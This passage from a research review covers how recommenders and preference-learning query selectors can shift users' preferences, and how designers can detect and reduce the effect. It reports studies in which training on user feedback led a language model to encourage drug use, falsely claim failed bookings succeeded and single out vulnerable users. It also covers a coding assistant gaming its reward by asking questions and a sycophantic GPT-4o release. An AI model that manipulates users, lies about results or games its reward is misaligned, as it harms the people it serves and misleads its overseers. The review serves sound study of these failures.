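Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers to this question. One is to judge each moment by the person's preferences at the time. In their example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once changed, he rates each later step at +100, so the recommender gains by influencing him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging every step by Bob's final preferences removes even the initial penalty. In the warehouse, a system that did this would gain by moving the manager from 0.45 to 0.55 and then deploying Fast.

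Judging an AI system by a person's original preferences can lead it to prevent that person from changing their mind. If a user started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would win him back if he lost interest. This standard can also reward the system for changing the original preferences. If a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, his original preferences would favor an assistant that pushes him into that career, even though he will then dislike it.

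Some other objectives compare the person's preferences with those they would have had without the system. Others accept a policy only if every preference the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as inaction. The second kind would stop the warehouse from replacing Careful with Fast, because a manager at 0.45 would object, but it would also stop a change that the manager later had good reason to welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes an intermediate position and lets a system shift preferences relative to a baseline, but only within a set budget.

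### Experiments with simulated users

An earlier experiment shows the misreported return on a larger scale. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences shifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Users chose less randomly in some regions of the preference space, which let a recommender get more engagement from them there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximize engagement over a whole session. They then used three sets of preferences to evaluate the items users chose.

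| Preferences used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender did better on the measure it was maximizing and worse on the other two. It moved users' preferences from where they started into one small region. The recommender that planned only for the present did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which manipulating users would improve the measure being maximized, so the experiment shows that training can produce manipulation when such an opportunity exists, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders have one.

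Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The 128,000 starting prompts covered four kinds of conversation. In one, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits and rewarded the model for giving it. In another, users couldn't see that a booking had failed and disliked hearing about errors.

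Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some cases, but in the booking task it led the model to replace lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user.

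The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the users' ratings to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen et al. from the same year in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that models that learn individual preferences could also gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

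### When asking becomes a way to avoid a penalty

The coding assistant Composer provides an example that involves both real users and questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how its developer, Cursor, turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In randomized comparisons, this made Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

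Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and corrected the reward. Composer asked questions because asking protected its score, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' agent avoided them because the answers would have lowered its score. In both cases, a question's effect on the system's score didn't match its value to the user. Cursor doesn't suggest that the questions changed what programmers wanted.

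Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train dialogue agents to ask questions. The agent in *Sherlock Your Queries* (2025) must identify a hidden item by questioning a simulated user, a language model that answers from a fixed description of the item. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to find out what a user wants before a research system starts work, and its formal model keeps the user's intent fixed throughout the dialogue. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards an agent for the result of a whole conversation, so that it learns both when to ask and what to ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method by Zhang et al. that scores questions by the accuracy of the final answer, also with simulated users.

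An agent trained to find a fixed target can't gain by changing the target. This is a protection during training, but it also means the training can't show whether the agent's questions would change a real user's preferences. If a developer later retrained such an agent on users' ratings, as Cursor does with Composer, the agent could gain from changing what users want.

### Does looking only one question ahead remove the incentive?

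Most of the preference learners described earlier choose the question with the highest predicted information gain. Their designers could fairly object that this method has no goal of influencing anyone, since it doesn't plan beyond the next answer and its formula doesn't reward a higher or lower w.

The objection holds for a selector that calculates its score from a fixed response model and never learns from the results of its sessions. It holds even for Wang and colleagues' method, which plans several questions ahead but assumes that preferences stay fixed. How far ahead a selector plans therefore matters less than whether influencing the user can change its score.

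Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show how an incentive can come from outside the selector. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it encounters, such as a change in its users' interests. There is an incentive to cause such a shift if it would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learning method would not learn to exploit it, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

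They tested this with a simple game in which an agent's reward depends on its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In any round, defecting gains half a point immediately, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and in ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward.

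This happened even when the replacement step came after every move. Krueger and colleagues think that an agent inclined to cooperate now had probably cooperated on the previous move too, so it tended to have a higher score when agents were compared. Q-learning, a standard method, also kept cooperating in three of five runs when it was set to ignore future rewards and had no population. So a learner designed to be short-sighted can still give up immediate reward for more reward later.

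A similar effect occurred in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests more than equally accurate ones trained normally.

A company could create the same kind of outer loop by comparing versions of a product. Suppose the warehouse company tries two one-step selectors that differ only in how they display the safety axis. For managers at 0.45, the first records 0.45 and reports a return of 0.565, while the second records 0.55 and reports a return of 0.575. If the company keeps the version with the higher reported return, it selects the one that pushes the recorded value up, even though neither selector's formula rewards that push.

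OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 involved a loop of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial suggested users liked it, and OpenAI launched it partly for that reason. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model was validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. The ratings influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so we can't tell from this case how much the second loop contributed. OpenAI also believes several other changes played a part.

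A one-step objective can reward influence without any outer loop if the person gives the score after the influence has taken effect. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to encourage harmful habits to get a better rating, even though each therapy conversation was only one exchange long. A query selector would have the same incentive if its designer scored it by a rating the user gave after each question instead of by predicted information.

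Even a selector scored only on information could gain by influencing the user if it planned ahead with a model in which questions change the user. An answer about Fast and Careful carries about seven times as much information when the manager's weight is 0.5 as when it is 0.9. If Fast and Careful were the only policies available, a selector that maximized the total information from future answers could gain by keeping the manager undecided.

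## How can designers detect and reduce these effects?

The most direct way to detect these effects is to apply the invariance standard by randomly assigning similar users to different ways of choosing questions and checking whether the recorded weights agree.

### Three groups of managers

Suppose the warehouse company recruits managers and assigns each to an adaptive, a random or a mirrored group. The learner chooses queries by its usual rule for the adaptive group and draws pairs of policies at random for the random group. For the mirrored group, it uses the usual rule but starts from the other end of the Pareto front, so if the usual session opens with Sprint and Fast, the mirrored session opens with Crawl and Careful. Afterwards, all the managers choose between the same held-out pairs, which the learner leaves out of its estimates. The pairs appear in random order, with each policy on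 a random side of the screen.

The held-out choices help to distinguish a change in the record from a change in the manager.

| Recorded weights | Held-out choices | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differ between groups | Differ in the same direction | The questions changed what managers choose, at least for a while |
| Differ between groups | Similar | The questions affected the record but not later choices |
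| Similar | Differ between groups | The questions changed later choices, and the estimates missed it |
| Similar | Similar | Any average effect is too small for the study to detect |

Repeating the held-out pairs a week later would show whether a change in choices lasts.

The number of managers needed depends on how large a difference matters and how much recorded weights vary between people. With a 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula is

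people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

A difference of 0.10 could be enough to change which policy the warehouse runs. If recorded weights have a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives 98 people per group, or 294 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many. A stricter threshold to account for the study's three comparisons between groups would raise the number per group from 98 to about 131.

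A single held-out pair is a weaker measure than a recorded weight. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of people who pick Fast on one pair would take about 385 people per group, so each manager should answer several pairs.

The random group can differ from the others even if the questions influence nobody. A Bayesian learner's estimate stays closer to its starting average when the answers are less informative, as answers to random questions usually are. If managers' weights averaged 0.65 and the learner started from 0.5, the random group would tend to have a lower average recorded weight for this reason alone. The designer could ask that group more questions until the learner's estimates were about as certain as those for the other groups. Comparing the adaptive and mirrored groups largely avoids the problem, because both use the same rule.

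Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. If the learner pushes each manager further towards their first pick, some weights will rise and others fall, and the average may not change. The designer should compare the spread of the weights as well.

### What existing logs can't show

Analysing old sessions would be cheaper than recruiting 300 managers. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) provides a test for this purpose. The test compares a model in which the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on the other options with a model in which they do, and checks whether the second fits better than chance would explain. On simulated choices among six items, it wrongly detected context effects slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, as intended. It found strong evidence of context effects in two surveys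 of how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to shops.

*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) gives a reason to doubt such findings. If the options people see and their preferences both depend on who they are, a context effect can appear in the data even when nobody is sensitive to context. The paper presents evidence of this in the same two travel surveys.

An adaptive learner creates this problem by design. Suppose half the managers have a weight of 0.3 and half have a weight of 0.7, and context affects none of them. After a few answers, the learner shows Fast and Careful to the 0.3 group, and Fast, Careful and Sprint to the 0.7 group. Among picks of Fast or Careful, Fast gets 17 per cent in the 0.3 group and 83 per cent in the 0.7 group. An analyst who pooled the logs could conclude that showing Sprint makes people prefer Fast. Adding this false effect to a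 model would even improve its predictions for new sessions from the same system, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that the effect is real.

### Cheap checks within one session

Some checks need only a few extra questions. For example, the learner can repeat a pair with the sides of the screen reversed to detect a habit of picking the left-hand option. This check would miss any influence that moves with the policy, such as an eye-catching clip, or a stretched safety axis, which stays the same when the sides are reversed. People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would hide a real effect.

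The learner can also repeat a pair in a different context. It might show Fast and Careful alone and later with Clumsy, or once after a question about Sprint and once after a question about Crawl. In *Pacos*, Li and Zhao (2023) asked 647 people to choose an online seller from each of two sets that had two sellers in common. In one set, 45 per cent chose the first of these sellers and 40 per cent chose the second. In the other, the shares were 25 and 53 per cent. With b = 10, a shift of that size would correspond to a push of about 0.09 in the warehouse.

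This check can detect decoys, compromise effects and contrast with earlier questions, but not an influence that is present in both showings. If the same context always comes second, the check also can't separate the effect of context from learning or fatigue, so the order should vary between users. Repeating questions can also reveal unstable answers, as in the consistency checks of Ghafouri and colleagues. Changed answers suggest steering if they mostly go in one direction.

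A single user gives too few answers to test for these effects. Reliably detecting a decoy that raised picks of Fast from 50 to 59 per cent would take about 480 independent answers with the decoy and 480 without it. Designers therefore have to combine the checks across users, which can reveal a bias in the system but not how much it changed a particular manager's choices.

### Putting context into the response model

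If the checks reveal an effect, a designer can try to correct for it in the response model. A correct model would also make the likelihood argument apply again, so a Bayesian learner could ignore how it chose its questions.

Seshadri and colleagues' model replaces each option's fixed value with a sum of influences from the other options on screen:

P(x from C) = exp(sum over other options z in C of u(x, z)) / sum over y in C of exp(sum over other options z in C of u(y, z))

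Here C is the set on screen, and u(x, z) combines the appeal of x with the effect of z's presence on it. The model can represent decoys and other context effects, but it has many unknowns, 29 for six policies and 2,449 for 50. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number by describing each policy with two short lists of numbers, one for how other policies affect its appeal and one for how it affects theirs.

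They also prove that data from sets of a single size can't determine the model. If people choose among three items and pick them 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, the model is compatible with any result when those items appear in pairs. Similarly, a learner that shows only pairs can't separate Fast's own appeal from the appeal it gains by appearing next to Careful.

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, work with scores instead of individual policies, which suits a learner that estimates weights. In their linear context logit, the importance of each objective depends on the average scores of the options on screen:

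weights used in set C = base weights + A × (average scores in C)

The answer then follows the usual logistic curve. The table A records how the average of each objective changes the importance of every objective. With speed and safety, A has four numbers and there are two base weights, however many policies the system has.

Tomlinson and Benson fitted this model to seven sets of choices from surveys and a travel website. They found significant context effects in all three sets with more than two options per choice (sushi, hotels and cars), but in only one of the four sets of paired choices. In the hotel data, people chose more expensive hotels when the other hotels had high star ratings. These results are correlations, and the website decided which hotels each person saw, so confounding could explain some of the effects.

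### When context and weight look the same

A simplified version of the linear context logit shows why a learner needs varied questions. Suppose the weight that governs a manager's answer is

weight used = w + a × (average speed on screen − 0.6)

After a few early picks of Fast, the learner keeps querying Sprint and Fast, whose average speed is 0.875. The answers suggest a weight of 0.67. The manager's weight may be 0.67 in every context, or it may be 0.56 and rise when fast policies are on screen, with a = 0.4. The table shows how often the manager would pick the faster policy under each explanation.

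| Explanation | Sprint over Fast | Fast over Careful | Careful over Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.67, no context effect | 54% | 80% | 84% |
| w = 0.56, a = 0.4 | 54% | 62% | 66% |

No number of queries about Sprint and Fast would distinguish these explanations. The learner would also need queries about slower policies, which an adaptive rule is unlikely to select once the learner assigns a high probability to the manager liking speed.

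For the full model, Tomlinson and Benson prove that two objectives require at least three sets whose average scores don't lie on one straight line. Fast, Careful, Brisk and Reckless each have two scores that add up to 1.1, so every average of them lies on the same line, and no number of questions about those four policies would be enough. A nearly straight Pareto front would make the estimates very imprecise for the same reason. Software can still produce an answer by favouring small context effects, but then the split between context and weight comes partly from that assumption.

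A push from the display creates the same problem. If a clip always pushes answers toward Fast by c, the learner can estimate only the sum of c and the utility gap from answers about Fast and Careful. To estimate the two separately, it has to remove or reverse the push on randomly chosen questions.

Even if a model fits perfectly and can predict how the manager's weight changes with the options, the designer still has to decide which set of options reveals the manager's real priorities. In the second explanation, the manager's weight is 0.56 when the average speed on screen is 0.6. If the designer instead treated an average of 0.5 as neutral, the same answers would give a weight of 0.52.

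### A model based on how people compare options

A learner can work with less data if it starts with a good theory of how people choose. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts Howes and colleagues' account for this purpose. In its version, people combine a noisy estimate of each option's value with attribute comparisons, which ignore small differences and are occasionally wrong. The learner never observes these estimates and comparisons, so it must average over all those the person might have made. Calculating this average exactly would be too slow, so the researchers trained one neural network to estimate the expected utilities and another to predict the resulting choices. They call the result the computationally rational choice surrogate. They also built a version that adds the shifting weights of the linear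 context logit.

The table shows how well each model predicted human choices that it hadn't seen during fitting. Lower numbers are better.

| Data | Options per choice | No context effects | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Compactness of voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
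| Value of rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The simpler linear model gave the best predictions for the cars, although its lead over the surrogate was not significant. It also did better than the surrogate alone on the voting districts. De Peuter and colleagues think the car data had too few sets of options to train the networks well.

The gains in prediction are modest. Across the roughly 5,400 choices in the voting data, the improvement from 3,432 to 3,276 means that the typical probability a model gave to the option people picked rose from about 53 to 54 per cent. The models differed much more in the preferences they inferred. The researchers compared each model's ranking of districts with rankings people had made separately, using a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement. The context-free model scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29 and the surrogate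 0.62. This test used only six sets of districts, and the models needed extra assumptions about their context settings to produce sensible rankings. It still suggests that a response model can predict choices almost as well as its rivals while recording quite different preferences.

De Peuter and colleagues also tested active questioning with the property data, in which each participant had ranked between 530 and 1,060 sets of three. For each of 75 participants, every model chose 25 questions by information gain and received the answers the person had already given. The surrogate and the combined version predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the simpler models did after every question. The test is useful evidence about learning from few answers, but it can't show how adaptive questioning affects people, because the participants had answered before any model chose a question.

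The surrogate also works only with a fixed number of options. A learner that sometimes shows two policies and sometimes three would need a separate surrogate for each number.

### How complex does the context model need to be?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a neural network that lets the designer decide how complicated context effects can be. It divides an option's utility into separate parts:

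utility of x in C = value of x alone + effect of each other option + effect of each pair of other options + …

A model can capture the effect of a decoy such as Clumsy with a term for a single option. A compromise effect needs a term for pairs of options, because Careful and Reckless together put Fast in the middle. Zhang and colleagues point out that choices reveal only relative effects. A learner could tell from choices that Clumsy helps Fast against Careful, but not whether it makes Fast more attractive or Careful less so. The learner needs only the relative effect to correct the record.

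In the survey of shopping trips, allowing for context reduced the error on new choices from 1.73 to 1.57 when only single options had effects, and to 1.53 with the full network. A network limited to single options and pairs fitted the data almost as well as the full one, with an error of 1.5339 compared with 1.5331, so designers may not need very complicated context effects. However, this is one of the surveys with evidence of confounding, so the error might have fallen partly because the options revealed something about the travellers.

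Most of these models leave out the order of the options on screen. Li and Zhao add a term for each position, alongside the terms for shifting weights and for comparisons between options. The data can separate the effect of position from the appeal of a policy only if each policy appears in different positions.

### Changing the questions

A designer can also reduce the influence of context without modelling it, most simply by asking about policies that differ widely. If the learner asked only about Sprint and Crawl, a push of 0.08 would cause an error of 0.05 in the weight, half the error for Fast and Careful. However, the learner would then depend more heavily on the weighted sum, because it would use answers about extreme policies to choose among moderate ones. A manager who refuses any policy with a safety score below 0.2 would always pick Crawl over Sprint, so the learner would record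 a low weight on speed even if that manager preferred Fast to Careful. Wide gaps also don't help when the push grows with the gap, as it does with a stretched axis.

Designers can also try to make any biases in individual questions cancel out. *System debiasing*, a set of slides on multi-criteria decision analysis, describes biases as most serious when they accumulate from one step of the process to the next. It lists earlier remedies, such as starting from different points and averaging the answers. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020) developed further cancellation techniques in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*.

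In the warehouse, the system could push Fast by 0.08 in half the questions and Careful by 0.08 in the other half. An indifferent manager would then pick Fast 69 per cent of the time in one half and 31 per cent in the other, and the learner would correctly record 0.50. A manager at 0.70 would get a record of about 0.68, because the two pushes change that manager's answers by different amounts. Balancing removes most of the bias but leaves a small error. It takes extra questions, and the designer has to know which contexts push in opposite directions and by how much. If the pushes were 0.08 and 0.04, an indifferent manager's record would still be too high by about 0.025.

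Mixing in random questions requires less knowledge of the biases. It keeps some variety in what the user sees and gives the designer data for checking the adaptive part. If a fifth of the questions are random and each carries a quarter as much information as an adaptive one, total information falls by 15 per cent, so a session of 20 questions would need about 24 to make up the loss. The random questions also have to include policies that the learner no longer favours, so a system that creates policies during training must use some computing time on ones that are unlikely to be deployed. Random selection won't remove a bias that affects every question, such as one caused by a badly drawn axis.

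### Changing the answers and the record

When managers are forced to choose, a small influence can decide what an undecided manager appears to want. Allowing the reply "about equal" reduces this problem. Suppose managers give that reply whenever they perceive a difference of less than 0.05, and a decoy shifts the perceived difference by 0.036 in favor of Fast. An indifferent manager who makes no random mistakes would always pick Fast if forced to choose, but would reply "about equal" if allowed to.

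The push still affects who gives that reply. Managers with weights from about 0.44 to 0.56 would call the policies equal without the push, but the push shifts that range to about 0.39 to 0.52, so a learner that ignored it would still overestimate w. A push of 0.08 would be enough to make the indifferent manager pick Fast even with the extra reply available. Managers can also use the extra reply as an easy way to finish a tiring session, and the reply doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability.

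The system could also record a range of weights instead of a single number. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, review methods that produce recommendations from incomplete information about preferences. One approach is to recommend a policy if it is at least as good as the alternatives for every weight in the range. If answers about Fast and Careful point to a weight of 0.70, and the designer thinks the display could have added or removed up to 0.08 of utility, the range is 0.60 to 0.80. Fast is better than Careful throughout that range, so the possible bias doesn't affect the decision. If the answers point to 0.55, the range is 0.45 to 0.65, and the system can't recommend either policy without more evidence.

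This approach shows which decisions depend on an uncertain weight. But the system sometimes has no recommendation, and the company then has to ask more questions or choose a default. The designer also has to estimate the largest plausible push, because a range that reflects only random error would become narrow after many answers, however biased they were.

None of these measures removes an incentive to influence users. To remove it, the designer has to score queries without counting their influence on users, for example by predicted information under a fixed response model. The company also has to stop using reported return or users' ratings to choose between versions of the selector. This means giving up an easy way to improve the product, and the company may keep a selector that users find tedious.

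### Can simulated users replace people?

Testing all these changes on people would be slow, and language models that imitate particular people, known as digital twins, might be a quicker substitute. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked the person and the twin the same new ones.

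One of their 19 studies measured decoy and compromise effects by having 501 people and their twins choose printers, televisions and phone plans. Each chose once between two options, once with a decoy added, and once with an added option that made one of the original two a compromise. The researchers wrote new product descriptions so that the model couldn't have seen them in training.

| Effect of the added option | People | Digital twins |
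|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Significant increase in choices of the target | No significant effect |
| Compromise | No significant effect overall | Significant decrease in choices of the middle option |

The people's results were more complicated than the textbook account, since a compromise effect appeared only among those who spent longer on their choices. The twins predicted individual choices better than chance, matching their human counterparts 58 per cent of the time with two options (chance is 50) and 55 to 59 per cent with three (chance is 33). A test that measured only accuracy could therefore make the twins seem useful even though they got both context effects wrong.

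The personal information also added little. Across all the studies, twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.746 for a model given only a person's demographic details and 0.734 for one given no information about the person.

In another study, Peng and colleagues tested whether people and twins tended to accept a default. People did so when choosing an energy supplier but not when deciding about organ donation. Twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and no significant effect for energy. The organ donation default is a well-known example, and the researchers had used its original wording. They suggest that the model's training data contained more about it than about the energy default. A designer who tests a famous bias on simulated users might therefore find it whether or not real users have it.

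Two other studies found similar gaps. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind these twins, found that the twins reproduced 6 of 10 effects that had replicated in people, and that they reversed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that language models copied a human preference for a particular currency less often as copying it became more costly. Likewise, a simulated warehouse manager might show a bias when Fast and Careful are equally good, but lose it at a different level of stakes than a real manager would. Newer models may imitate people better, but a designer would need human data to find out.

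Simulated users with programmed preferences are still useful for checking the method. De Peuter and colleagues used them to test their learner on the design of car crash structures and drainage networks, and it made good recommendations after about 10 questions. Those users followed the learner's own response model. A harder test would give simulated managers a known weight and a push that the learner's model leaves out. The company could first run the three-group experiment on these simulated managers to see whether its analysis can detect the push with 98 managers per group. It could then recruit real managers to measure the push's actual size.
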